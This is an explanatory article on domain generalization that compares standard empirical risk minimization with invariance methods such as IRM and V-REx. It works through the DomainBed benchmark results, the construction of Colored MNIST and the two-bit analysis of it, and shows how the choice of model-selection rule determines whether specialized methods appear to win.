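# When specialized domain generalization methods beat standard training

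## What is a domain generalization method, and what counts as beating standard training?

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it works on a source that supplied no data. The sources might be hospitals, wildlife cameras or styles of drawing. Researchers call each one a domain or, in work that borrows from causal inference, an environment. Gilles Blanchard and co-workers first posed the problem in 2011 for flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for measuring cells. Most work since then has dealt with images, according to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025). A related problem, domain adaptation, is easier because the learner gets some data from the test domain in advance, usually without labels.

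The usual illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which imagines a photo collection where most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network can reduce its training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Now suppose the photos come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs between them, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Shuffling the two collections together discards this information, which many specialized methods try to use.

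### Domains, features and the standard objective

Each domain $d$ is a probability distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, from which the learner has $n_d$ examples. The model consists of a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a label. Its prediction is $w(\phi(x))$.

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It pools the data from all $N$ training domains and looks for the model with the smallest average loss $\ell$:

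$$\min_{w,\,\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i^d)),\,y_i^d\big)$$

This version gives every domain equal weight. Weighting every example equally instead makes a difference only if the domains differ in size.

A domain generalization method changes this recipe, usually with the domain labels that ERM ignores. It may add an invariance penalty, a term in the loss that grows when the model behaves differently across training domains. It may also push the features from different domains towards the same distribution, give more weight to domains with large errors, or blend images from different domains. Weight averaging combines several trained models or checkpoints into one model by averaging their parameters, so it doesn't change the loss or need domain labels.

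Much of the theory distinguishes invariant features, which have the same link to the label in every domain under consideration, from spurious features, which predict the label in training but whose link to it changes from domain to domain. Arjovsky and colleagues use a numerical example to show why ERM relies on spurious features. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so $X_2$ tracks $Y$ fairly closely. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. In a domain with $\sigma^2=10$ those weights are 0.09 and 0.91; with $\sigma^2=20$ they are 0.05 and 0.95. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both domains.

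The invariant rule is also much less accurate in training. Its mean squared error in the first domain is 10, against 0.91 for the regression that uses both inputs. ERM is therefore right to use $X_2$ as long as new data resemble the old. If $X_2$ no longer tracks the target in a new domain (Arjovsky and colleagues suggest fixing it at a million), the pooled model's error becomes enormous, while the invariant rule predicts as well as before. A method that discards spurious features gives up accuracy on familiar data, which is worthwhile only if such a shift occurs.

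### Two ways for a new domain to differ

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of change between training and test data. In correlation shift, the same features appear in both, but their relationship to the labels changes. The paper's example is Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits in which colour is strongly associated with the label during training and the association flips at test time. In diversity shift, the test data contain kinds of input that were absent from training. For example, PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a model trained on three of these styles is tested on the fourth.

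They also put numbers on both. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and consider only features $z$ that do not determine the label. Call $\mathcal{S}$ the set of such features that occur on one side only, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set that occur on both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

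The left-hand quantity measures how much probability falls on features found only in the training data or only in the test data. The right-hand one measures how much the label distribution for a shared feature differs between the two, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues estimated them by training a network to distinguish training examples from test examples and then examining its learned features. Most datasets had a lot of one shift and little of the other, and most algorithms beat ERM on at most one of these two groups of datasets. A claim that a method beats ERM therefore needs to specify the kind of shift.

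### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020 the field had dozens of methods with published gains, but researchers had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared ERM with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic, and the domains in Rotated MNIST are digits rotated by angles from 0 to 75 degrees. The other five datasets contain more natural variation. The sizes below come from *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

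| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | four existing photo collections | 5 | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, real photos | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

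The protocol trains on all domains but one, tests on the held-out domain, and repeats this for each domain. For each combination of method and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are values fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. They trained a model with each setting and kept one. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices so that the error bars would reflect luck in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

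Choosing which of the 20 models to keep is hard because the test domain is supposed to supply no data. DomainBed offers three methods. Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools these held-out fifths and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn, scores every hyperparameter setting on the held-out domains, and retrains with the best setting on all the training domains. It treats the domains as draws from one larger population of domains. Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain, which a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited oracle selection to 20 evaluations on that data, one per setting at the end of training, and did not consider it a valid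 way to benchmark.

These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent:

| Selection rule | ERM | Best specialized method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 0.9 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 0.5 |

CORAL and MMD both match feature statistics across domains. None of the eight methods beat ERM by as much as one point under any model-selection rule, and two trailed it by a point or more with training-domain validation.

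An average over seven such different datasets can hide gains on individual ones. Mixup, which blends images and labels from pairs of domains, scored 69.0 on Office-Home against 67.5 for ERM, and under oracle selection there was a gap of nearly twelve points on the coloured digits. An average can also make a method look worse than it generally is. The weakest method under training-domain validation gives extra weight to the domains with the largest errors, and most of its shortfall comes from DomainNet alone. DomainBed showed that none of the eight methods was a better default than ERM across the board.

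### Has the result held up?

In three 2026 studies, specialized methods largely failed to beat standard training (ERM). *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on motion-sensor data with thirteen training objectives. When models were chosen without looking at the test domain, no alternative objective significantly beat ERM. The best alternative across datasets was ahead by 0.8 points, which was within the noise, and it was itself an enhanced version of ERM. On images, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares ERM with IRM, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, on top of a frozen feature extractor. Both scored 62.2 on PACS, while ERM scored 74.3 to IRM's 74.5 on VLCS and 56.5 to IRM's 56.1 on Office-Home. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling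 for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that a newer specialized method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below ERM on all four datasets tested. This is weak evidence that the method does harm, because four differences in the same direction give a p-value of only 0.125 before any correction.

The results are less clear for models that combine several types of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on video, audio, text and vibration signals, with equal tuning and training-domain validation, and concluded that specialized methods offer only marginal gains. Some of the gains they measured were larger. On motor fault diagnosis, the best method reached 78.2% against 69.9% for ERM, and on kitchen videos with three input types, the best method led ERM by about five points. But the rankings changed between tasks. A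 method that did very well on the kitchen videos came last on motor fault diagnosis, below ERM. On sentiment analysis, the best gain was under one point.

The benchmarks may be one reason ERM is so hard to beat. Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular datasets contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses spurious features. On such data, models that do better in the training domains also do better in the test domain, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a contrasting case, a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model that learned to look for the tube would miss patients who had not yet been treated. If Salaudeen,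 Koyejo and colleagues are right, the DomainBed averages are little help in predicting how well a method would handle cases like that one.

### What a fair win requires

A method beats ERM fairly if it performs better with the same architecture, pretraining, tuning budget, selection rule and information. A difference in any one of these can produce a gain by itself.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that standard training (ERM) outscored the best published result on all four datasets they checked, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5 against 65.5. They attributed this mostly to a bigger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledged that some competing methods might improve as much with the same changes. Napoli and Borin found that changing the architecture helped more than changing the training objective. One modification gained 1.4 points across datasets on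 its own, and combinations of components gained up to 4.9 points when the sensor's position on the body changed.

Pretraining complicates the comparison most, because nearly all of these models start from a network already trained on a large image collection, which may resemble the "unseen" domain. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole pretrained network with training only its last layer. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%), so much of the accuracy must have come from the pretraining rather than the training domains. With a network pretrained without labels, fine-tuning the whole network did better (57.3% against 43.4%). Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, reached a similar view with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Before any fine-tuning,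 they measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its correct label. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on the well-matched images but could be almost zero on the badly matched ones. Every method they tested did poorly on the badly matched images.

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, tuned ERM more thoroughly and raised its score on the five natural datasets from 64.2 to 68.9, above the best earlier method's 68.1. The changes were training for longer, reusing the validation data, starting from better pretrained weights and averaging the weights during training. This is not quite a fair win for ERM either, because the starting weights differed, and it is debatable whether weight averaging belongs in the baseline at all. Still, the result shows how much of a published gain can disappear against a stronger baseline. MIRO,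 which keeps features close to their pretrained state, added 1.7 points to plain ERM but only 0.5 to the improved version.

The selection rule matters at least as much. ERM's DomainBed average ranges from 63.8 to 68.9 depending on the rule. That spread is far larger than any method's lead, although the coloured digits account for much of it. Napoli and Borin found that for their fullest combinations of components, selection on the training domains achieved only 53% of the gain available to an oracle when the dataset changed, and 26% when the sensor position changed. Yu and colleagues point out that test data can also leak in less obviously, if a researcher narrows the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results. They recommend scoring each trained model on several test domains at once, which leaves less room to tune for any one of them.

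Even with all of this equal, how accuracy is measured matters. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling dissimilar test examples into one accuracy figure can hide failures on a coherent subset of them.

### Where a win can come from

Some wins come from a better objective or training procedure. The method is trained on the same examples and domain labels that were available to ERM, but makes better use of them. Most papers in the field claim this kind of win, and DomainBed tested for it.

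Others come from extra labels. Suppose every bird photo is annotated with its background as well as the bird. The data then fall into groups, each defined by a label and a spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Training can then target worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The gain may be large, but annotation costs money, and the method should be compared with an ERM model whose trainer had the same labels and could, for example, use them to rebalance the data.

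The remaining source is knowledge of the shift. Someone who knows that the test digits will be rotated can rotate the training digits, and then plain ERM is enough. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled this out for Rotated MNIST because it gives the answer away, though it may be sensible in practice. Someone may also have a description of the new domain. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a description lowers the best achievable error when the right answer for the same input changes with the domain and the description helps to tell which answer applies. For example, one annotator might call a sentence offensive 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If both annotators are equally likely, a model without the annotator's identity is wrong at least half the time, while a model with it can be wrong only 10% of the time. Where a single classifier suits every domain, as Zhu and colleagues believe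 it does on the standard image benchmarks, pooled ERM is at no disadvantage without the description.

Oracle selection also belongs under this heading. Tuning a penalty's strength on the test domain uses knowledge of the shift, however good the penalty's objective is.

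## Why do invariance methods win on coloured digits?

The largest lead over standard training (ERM) on Colored MNIST was nearly twelve points in DomainBed, compared with close to fifty in the original experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues created the dataset to demonstrate IRM, and researchers still use it to introduce new methods. Because its designers fixed every probability in the dataset, a reader can work out by hand why ERM fails and why an invariance penalty helps.

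### Building the dataset

Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The task has two classes, and the designers make each example in three steps:

1. They label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. They flip each label with probability 25%. The model has to predict the label that results.
3. They colour the digit red if its label is now 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain. This probability is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

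| | Training domain A | Training domain B | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |

"Shape" here means only whether the digit is below five. The order of the steps matters because the colour depends on the label after flipping. A handwritten 3 whose label has flipped to 1 is usually red in training, so a model can usually predict the flipped label from the digit's colour but not from its shape.

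The coloured-digit benchmark has barely changed since 2019. *GRIT* (2025), which introduces a method that learns from matched pairs of images, uses the same label flips and three colour probabilities, with 25,000 digits in each training domain and 10,000 in the test domain.

### The task in two bits

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour. When the two training domains are pooled, colour is right 85% of the time on average and shape is right 75% of the time. The choice between them matters only when they disagree. Shape is right and colour wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, while colour is right and shape wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. Colour is therefore right in about 65% of the disagreements, so the most accurate rule on the pooled data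 always follows colour.

A rule based on colour is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time, as in training. Kamath and colleagues also computed the squared loss, coding the labels as +1 and −1 and halving the square. At test, the ERM predictor has a loss of 0.985 and the shape predictor 0.375. ERM does considerably worse than a model that ignores the picture and always outputs zero, which would have a loss of 0.5.

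Minimizing the error in the worst training domain instead of the average, as GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) does, doesn't help here, because the colour rule's worst training error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a solution that minimizes the worst domain error also solves a weighted version of ERM. Any weighted average of the colour rule's two training errors, 10% and 20%, is below the shape rule's 25%. To learn the shape rule, a method has to take account of the difference between the colour rule's two errors.

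### The IRM objective

IRM looks for features on which one classifier is the best choice in every training domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d$$

$R_d$ is the average loss of the model $w\circ\phi$ in domain $d$, and $\bar w$ ranges over all classifiers that use the same features. Without the constraint, this would be ERM. The constraint requires that no other classifier on the same features have a lower loss than $w$ in any domain. For squared error and for log loss, the usual loss in classification, this means that examples with the same features must have the same average label in every domain.

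The constraint is hard to handle because checking it requires solving a separate optimization problem for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalizing the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain. In their linear example, this penalty jumps at the solution they wanted. As the features contain less of the spurious input, the best classifier needs a larger weight on it, so the penalty grows until the input is gone and then suddenly drops. They therefore penalized the slope of the loss instead, which changes smoothly.

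There was a further loophole: a model could make the penalty small by shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier to match. They closed it by fixing the classifier to the number 1. The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{d}\Big[R_d(\phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R_d(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Now $\phi$ outputs the prediction itself. With two classes, this is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of label 1 to that of label 0. The multiplier $w$ scales the output and is fixed at 1. The gradient $\nabla$ is the rate at which the loss in domain $d$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1. It is zero when no rescaling of the output would improve the predictions in that domain. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a nonzero gradient counts relative to the ordinary loss, and $\lambda=0$ gives ERM.

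### Why the penalty falls on colour

Suppose a model outputs $+a$ for a red digit and $-a$ for a green one. In a domain where colour agrees with the label with probability $q$, log loss is lowest when $a=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. This is $\ln 9\approx2.20$ in the 90% domain and $\ln 4\approx1.39$ in the 80% domain, so no single value of $a$ is best in both. For a model that uses shape in the same way, the best value is $\ln 3\approx1.10$ in both domains.

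With only colour available, ERM would learn log-odds of $a=\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx1.73$, which is too low for the 90% domain and too high for the 80% domain. The IRMv1 gradient for this rule is $a(0.85-q)$, where $q$ is 0.9 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, so the gradients are about −0.087 and +0.087. Their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015, compared with zero for the shape rule.

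The shape rule has a higher log loss than the colour rule (1.125 against 0.845, summed over the two domains), but it has no penalty, so its total is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. A model that always outputs zero also has no penalty, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, but its loss is 1.386. Above that value of $\lambda$, the shape rule therefore has the lowest total of the three.

The advantage of invariance methods on coloured digits depends on the training domains. Kamath and colleagues found that an IRMv1-type constraint can select a predictor that generalizes worse than ERM when the training domains are different.

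### V-REx: penalizing unequal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their method, V-REx, adds up the losses of the training domains, which they call risks, and penalizes the variance between them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{d=1}^{N}R_d(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_N(\theta)\}$$

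Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Error rates make the effect easy to see:

| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The colour rule scores $0.30+0.0025\beta$ and the shape rule 0.50, so the shape rule has the lower score when $\beta$ exceeds 80. Many implementations average the risks instead of adding them, which lowers the threshold to 40. Above the threshold, minimizing the V-REx objective raises the error in the easier domain from 10% to 25% to make the errors equal across domains. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counterintuitive.

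Real training uses log loss because an error rate changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. With log loss, the colour rule from the IRM calculation has risks of 0.336 and 0.509, while the shape rule has a risk of 0.562 in both domains. The threshold for $\beta$ is then about 37 when the risks are added. Each colour risk is 0.087 from their average, which is also the size of the IRMv1 gradient. In this example, both quantities equal $a$ times the gap between a domain's colour agreement and the pooled 85%, so the two penalties depend on the same gap.

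A network can also rely on colour a little, so training needn't flip from one rule to the other at a threshold. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analysed what happens in between, borrowing the mathematics that physicists use for magnets. In their simplest model, a penalty that acts on the final prediction leaves a feature with the weight

$$|c|=\frac{s-\mu}{m+\lambda\gamma}$$

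where $s$ is the strength of the feature's association with the label and $\mu$ is the weight decay, a standard pressure towards small parameters. The curvature of the ordinary loss is $m$, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature's association varies between domains. The formula applies when $s$ exceeds $\mu$. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ only enlarges the denominator, so the feature fades but never quite disappears.

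V-REx followed this pattern in the simulations, with a small deviation at large penalties. IRM starts the same way, but its path can reverse direction or drop sharply when the penalty is strong. GroupDRO reduced the use of the shortcut at first, then levelled off above zero. Wang and colleagues saw the same broad patterns in small neural networks. They also found that the penalties began to damage the stable features earlier with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192.

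### The scores

The table shows percentage accuracies from the original IRM experiment and from Krueger and colleagues, who kept its hyperparameters and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| GroupDRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75 | 75 |

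The results match the two-bit calculation. ERM and GroupDRO rely on colour, and their accuracy collapses at test. IRM and V-REx score about 16 points lower in training but about 50 points higher at test. The difference between IRM and V-REx is too small to mean much, since IRM's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across ten runs.

ERM's training accuracy was 87.4%, but the best rule based on shape and colour is right only 85% of the time on average, so the network must have memorized some individual examples. IRM did not completely stop the model from using colour. Its accuracy was about four points lower at test than in training, whereas a rule based only on shape would do equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the model's output, and the curves for the different domains were close but diverged at the extremes. They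 suspected that there were too few examples there to estimate such small differences.

Plain ERM on grey images beat both IRM and V-REx, but removing colour requires knowing in advance that it is the false cue. IRM and V-REx learned this from domain labels alone, although their results also depend on the chosen penalty weight and the warm-up period without the penalty.

Later methods score almost as well as the grey model. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) introduced EQRM, which treats the training domains as a sample from a wider distribution and minimizes a high quantile of the risk across that distribution. Raising the quantile towards 100% forces the training risks closer together, much as V-REx does. After an initial period of ERM training, EQRM scored 71.4, V-REx 71.6 and IRM 69.7, compared with 72.1 for the grey model. ERM alone scored 27.9 and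 GroupDRO 29.0.

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports 72.3 for A-IRM, a version of IRM that searches for useful training domains automatically, compared with 66.8 for ordinary IRM. Ordinary IRM also rose to 72.2 when the colour-swap probabilities in training were 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 20%. This shows that IRM benefits from a larger contrast between domains, but it is weak evidence of an advantage over ERM. With swaps of 20% and 80% and domains of equal size, colour agrees with the label half the time in the pooled data, so ERM would gain nothing from using colour either.

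### Why a quarter of the labels are wrong

The result depends on the flipped labels. Without any flips, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour only 85% of the time. In the two-bit version, colour becomes the better cue once the flip rate passes 15%.

With a finite training set, label noise can push ERM towards the spurious feature even when the invariant one is more accurate. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, showed how this happens in a linear classifier with many more inputs than examples, which can fit its entire training set, wrong labels included. It can rely on either the invariant or the spurious feature and memorize the examples that feature gets wrong. Both solutions bring the training loss close to zero, but gradient descent tends towards the one with smaller weights, and each memorized example makes the weights larger.

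They proved that, with high probability, the invariant solution has weights at least as large as the spurious one if

$$\|w_{\mathrm{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\mathrm{spu}}\|^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the extra weight that the invariant feature requires, for example because it is harder to extract. On the right, $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is the weight needed to memorize one of them. Here $\gamma$ is how often the spurious feature agrees with the correct label, and $\eta$ is the share of flipped labels.

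The product $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ is how many more examples the spurious solution has to memorize than the invariant one. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves it, because the invariant solution then has many exceptions to memorize too. Collecting more data raises it again. In a simulation with a spurious feature that was right 99% of the time, ERM classified the rare exceptions almost perfectly when the labels were clean. As Qiao and Low added label noise, its errors on those exceptions rose much faster than its errors on common examples.

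Colored MNIST is a harder case than this model because its colours follow the flipped labels. Each training domain has 25,000 images. Across these domains, a classifier that uses shape has to memorize about 12,500 examples, while one that uses colour has to memorize only about 7,500. Colour therefore has an advantage in addition to being easier to learn.

Invariance penalties also make memorization itself harder. Qiao and Low wrote the IRMv1 gradient for a single example as the ERM gradient multiplied by

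$$1+2\lambda z\big[\sigma(z)+z\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))-y\big]$$

where $z$ is the log-odds that the model outputs, $\sigma$ converts it to a probability and $y$ is the label. If $\lambda$ is large, this factor turns negative as soon as the model becomes slightly confident in the given label. Training then pushes the prediction back towards uncertainty. A model can't memorize a wrong label without becoming confident in it, so this gets in the way. V-REx has a similar property, while ERM and Mixup lack it.

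Qiao and Low's experiments on Colored MNIST agreed with the analysis. ERM was competitive when there was almost no label noise, but IRM and V-REx did much better than ERM as the noise increased towards 25%. When Qiao and Low trained four times as long at 25% noise, ERM, Mixup and GroupDRO memorized many of the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties memorized far fewer. All these comparisons used oracle selection.

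The advantage did not carry over to natural images. Qiao and Low flipped 10% or 25% of the training labels in PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. IRM scored below ERM in all eight comparisons. V-REx beat ERM in one, by 0.4 points, and tied it in another. Results were more mixed on Waterbirds, where the background is the false cue, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. With 10% label noise, V-REx had a worst-group accuracy of 69.9 against ERM's 65.4 on one version of CelebA, and 60.2 against 63.1 on another.

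Qiao and Low suggest several explanations. Pretrained networks need less training, which leaves less time to memorize. The false cue may not be easier to learn than the true one. Gender is probably harder to recognize in a portrait than hair colour, whereas red and green in Colored MNIST are trivial to tell apart. The domains may also be too similar. When they split Waterbirds and CelebA into two domains, the strength of the false cue differed between the domains by less than two percentage points, compared with ten in Colored MNIST.

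### What the designers built in

Colored MNIST has several properties that the invariance methods need, and changing any one of them can remove the win.

ERM fails because colour is more reliable than shape in training. In the two-bit version, a flip rate of 5% would be enough to reverse this.

Colour's reliability also varies between the training domains. If it were 85% in both, the colour rule would have the same risk and the same best log-odds in each. Its IRM and V-REx penalties would then be zero, and both methods would learn it, just as ERM does.

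Shape, by contrast, is equally reliable in every domain. Suppose the designers had flipped 10% of the labels in one domain and 30% in the other, without changing the colour probabilities. The shape rule's errors would then be 10% and 30%, against 10% and 20% for colour. Colour would have lower total error and lower variance, so V-REx would favour it at any penalty weight. The best log-odds for shape would also differ between domains, $\ln 9$ against $\ln\frac{7}{3}$, so IRMv1 would penalize it. IRM works better with uneven noise in regression, because extra noise in the target raises the loss but doesn't change the best prediction. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did poorly on regression tasks of this kind, while IRM succeeded.

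The mix of digits and classes is also the same in each domain. Krueger and colleagues removed this match by varying the balance of classes, individual digits or shades of colour between the training domains. V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants, but both performed poorly when the imbalance was severe. In a random search over 340 hyperparameter settings at severe imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials with unbalanced classes, 23.7% with unbalanced digits and 2.0% with unbalanced shades.

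Finally, the designers reversed the colours at test. The colour rule's accuracy is the rate at which colour agrees with the label, and the shape rule's is always 75%. The shape rule is more accurate only if agreement falls below 75%. It would be five points better at 70% agreement and ten points worse at 85%.

Testing on a single reversed domain also can't show that a model ignores colour, because a model that used colour backwards would score 90%. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that the usual evaluation doesn't fully measure invariance, and they recommend testing each model in several environments.

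## Does the win on coloured digits survive fair tuning?

IRM's win on coloured digits disappears when researchers tune it without looking at the reversed colours. With training-domain validation, DomainBed reports average accuracies on Colored MNIST of 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM. With oracle selection, IRM averaged 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Each figure averages three tests, only one of which repeats the original experiment.

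### Scores by selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each coloured domain in turn and trained on the other two. The three middle columns show the accuracy on each held-out domain, and their headings show how often colour agrees with the label in that domain.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
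| | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

The 10% column is the original test. With training-domain validation, both methods get about 10% on it, which is what a rule based only on colour would score. They average about 52% because they reach about 73% on each of the other two tests.

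ERM does well on those two because pooling the training domains nearly cancels the false cue. With the 90% domain held out, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other, or 45% overall. With the 80% domain held out, the pooled figure is 50%. Colour then does little to predict the label, so ERM learns shape without a penalty. The 52% average, which is close to chance, combines two good models with one that is wrong nine times in ten. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) warn in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* that averages over domains can hide a failure in the worst one, as happens here to an extreme degree.

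Later DomainBed scores in *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) are similar. IRM scores 52.0 and ERM 51.5 with training-domain validation, while IRM scores 67.7 and ERM 57.8 with oracle selection.

### Why validation chooses the colour model

With the reversed domain held out, training-domain validation leads to a colour-using model in four steps:

1. The search trains 20 IRM models on the domains where colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time. It draws the penalty weight for each from a range of 0.1 to 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale.
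2. In the two-bit calculation, the shape rule has the lower total loss only when the weight exceeds about 19. Roughly two in five draws fall below that, so almost every search includes several models with a penalty too weak to discourage colour.
3. On held-out images from the training domains, a model that follows colour can reach about 85%. A model that ignores colour can reach at most 75%.
4. The rule keeps the model with the highest validation accuracy, which is one that uses colour.

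A better penalty doesn't solve this problem, because the more completely it removes colour, the lower the model's validation accuracy. Ramé and colleagues tried V-REx and several penalties on differences between the domains' gradients, with and without refinements such as a warm-up period. On the reversed domain, every version scored between 9.8% and 10.2% with training-domain validation, and between 29% and 66% with oracle selection. One method in their wider comparison, ARM, averaged 56.2% with training-domain validation, but it adapts to the test data as it makes predictions.

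Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation also fails. When the reversed domain is the test domain, the procedure trains on one of the remaining two domains and validates on the other. A colour rule learned in one scores 80% or 90% on the other, depending on the direction, so it again gets a higher validation score than a shape rule.

In the other two tests, this rule has a different problem. Each validation model is trained on only one domain, so nothing in its data shows that colour is unreliable. It learns to predict from colour and is then scored on a domain where the link between colour and label is reversed. With the 90% domain held out, for example, the colour rules score 10% and 20% in validation. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so cross-validation can favour hyperparameters that prevent learning. This probably explains why so many scores in those two columns are close to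 50%. IRM's 2.1-point lead comes entirely from those columns, so it is not evidence that the penalty stopped the network from relying on colour.

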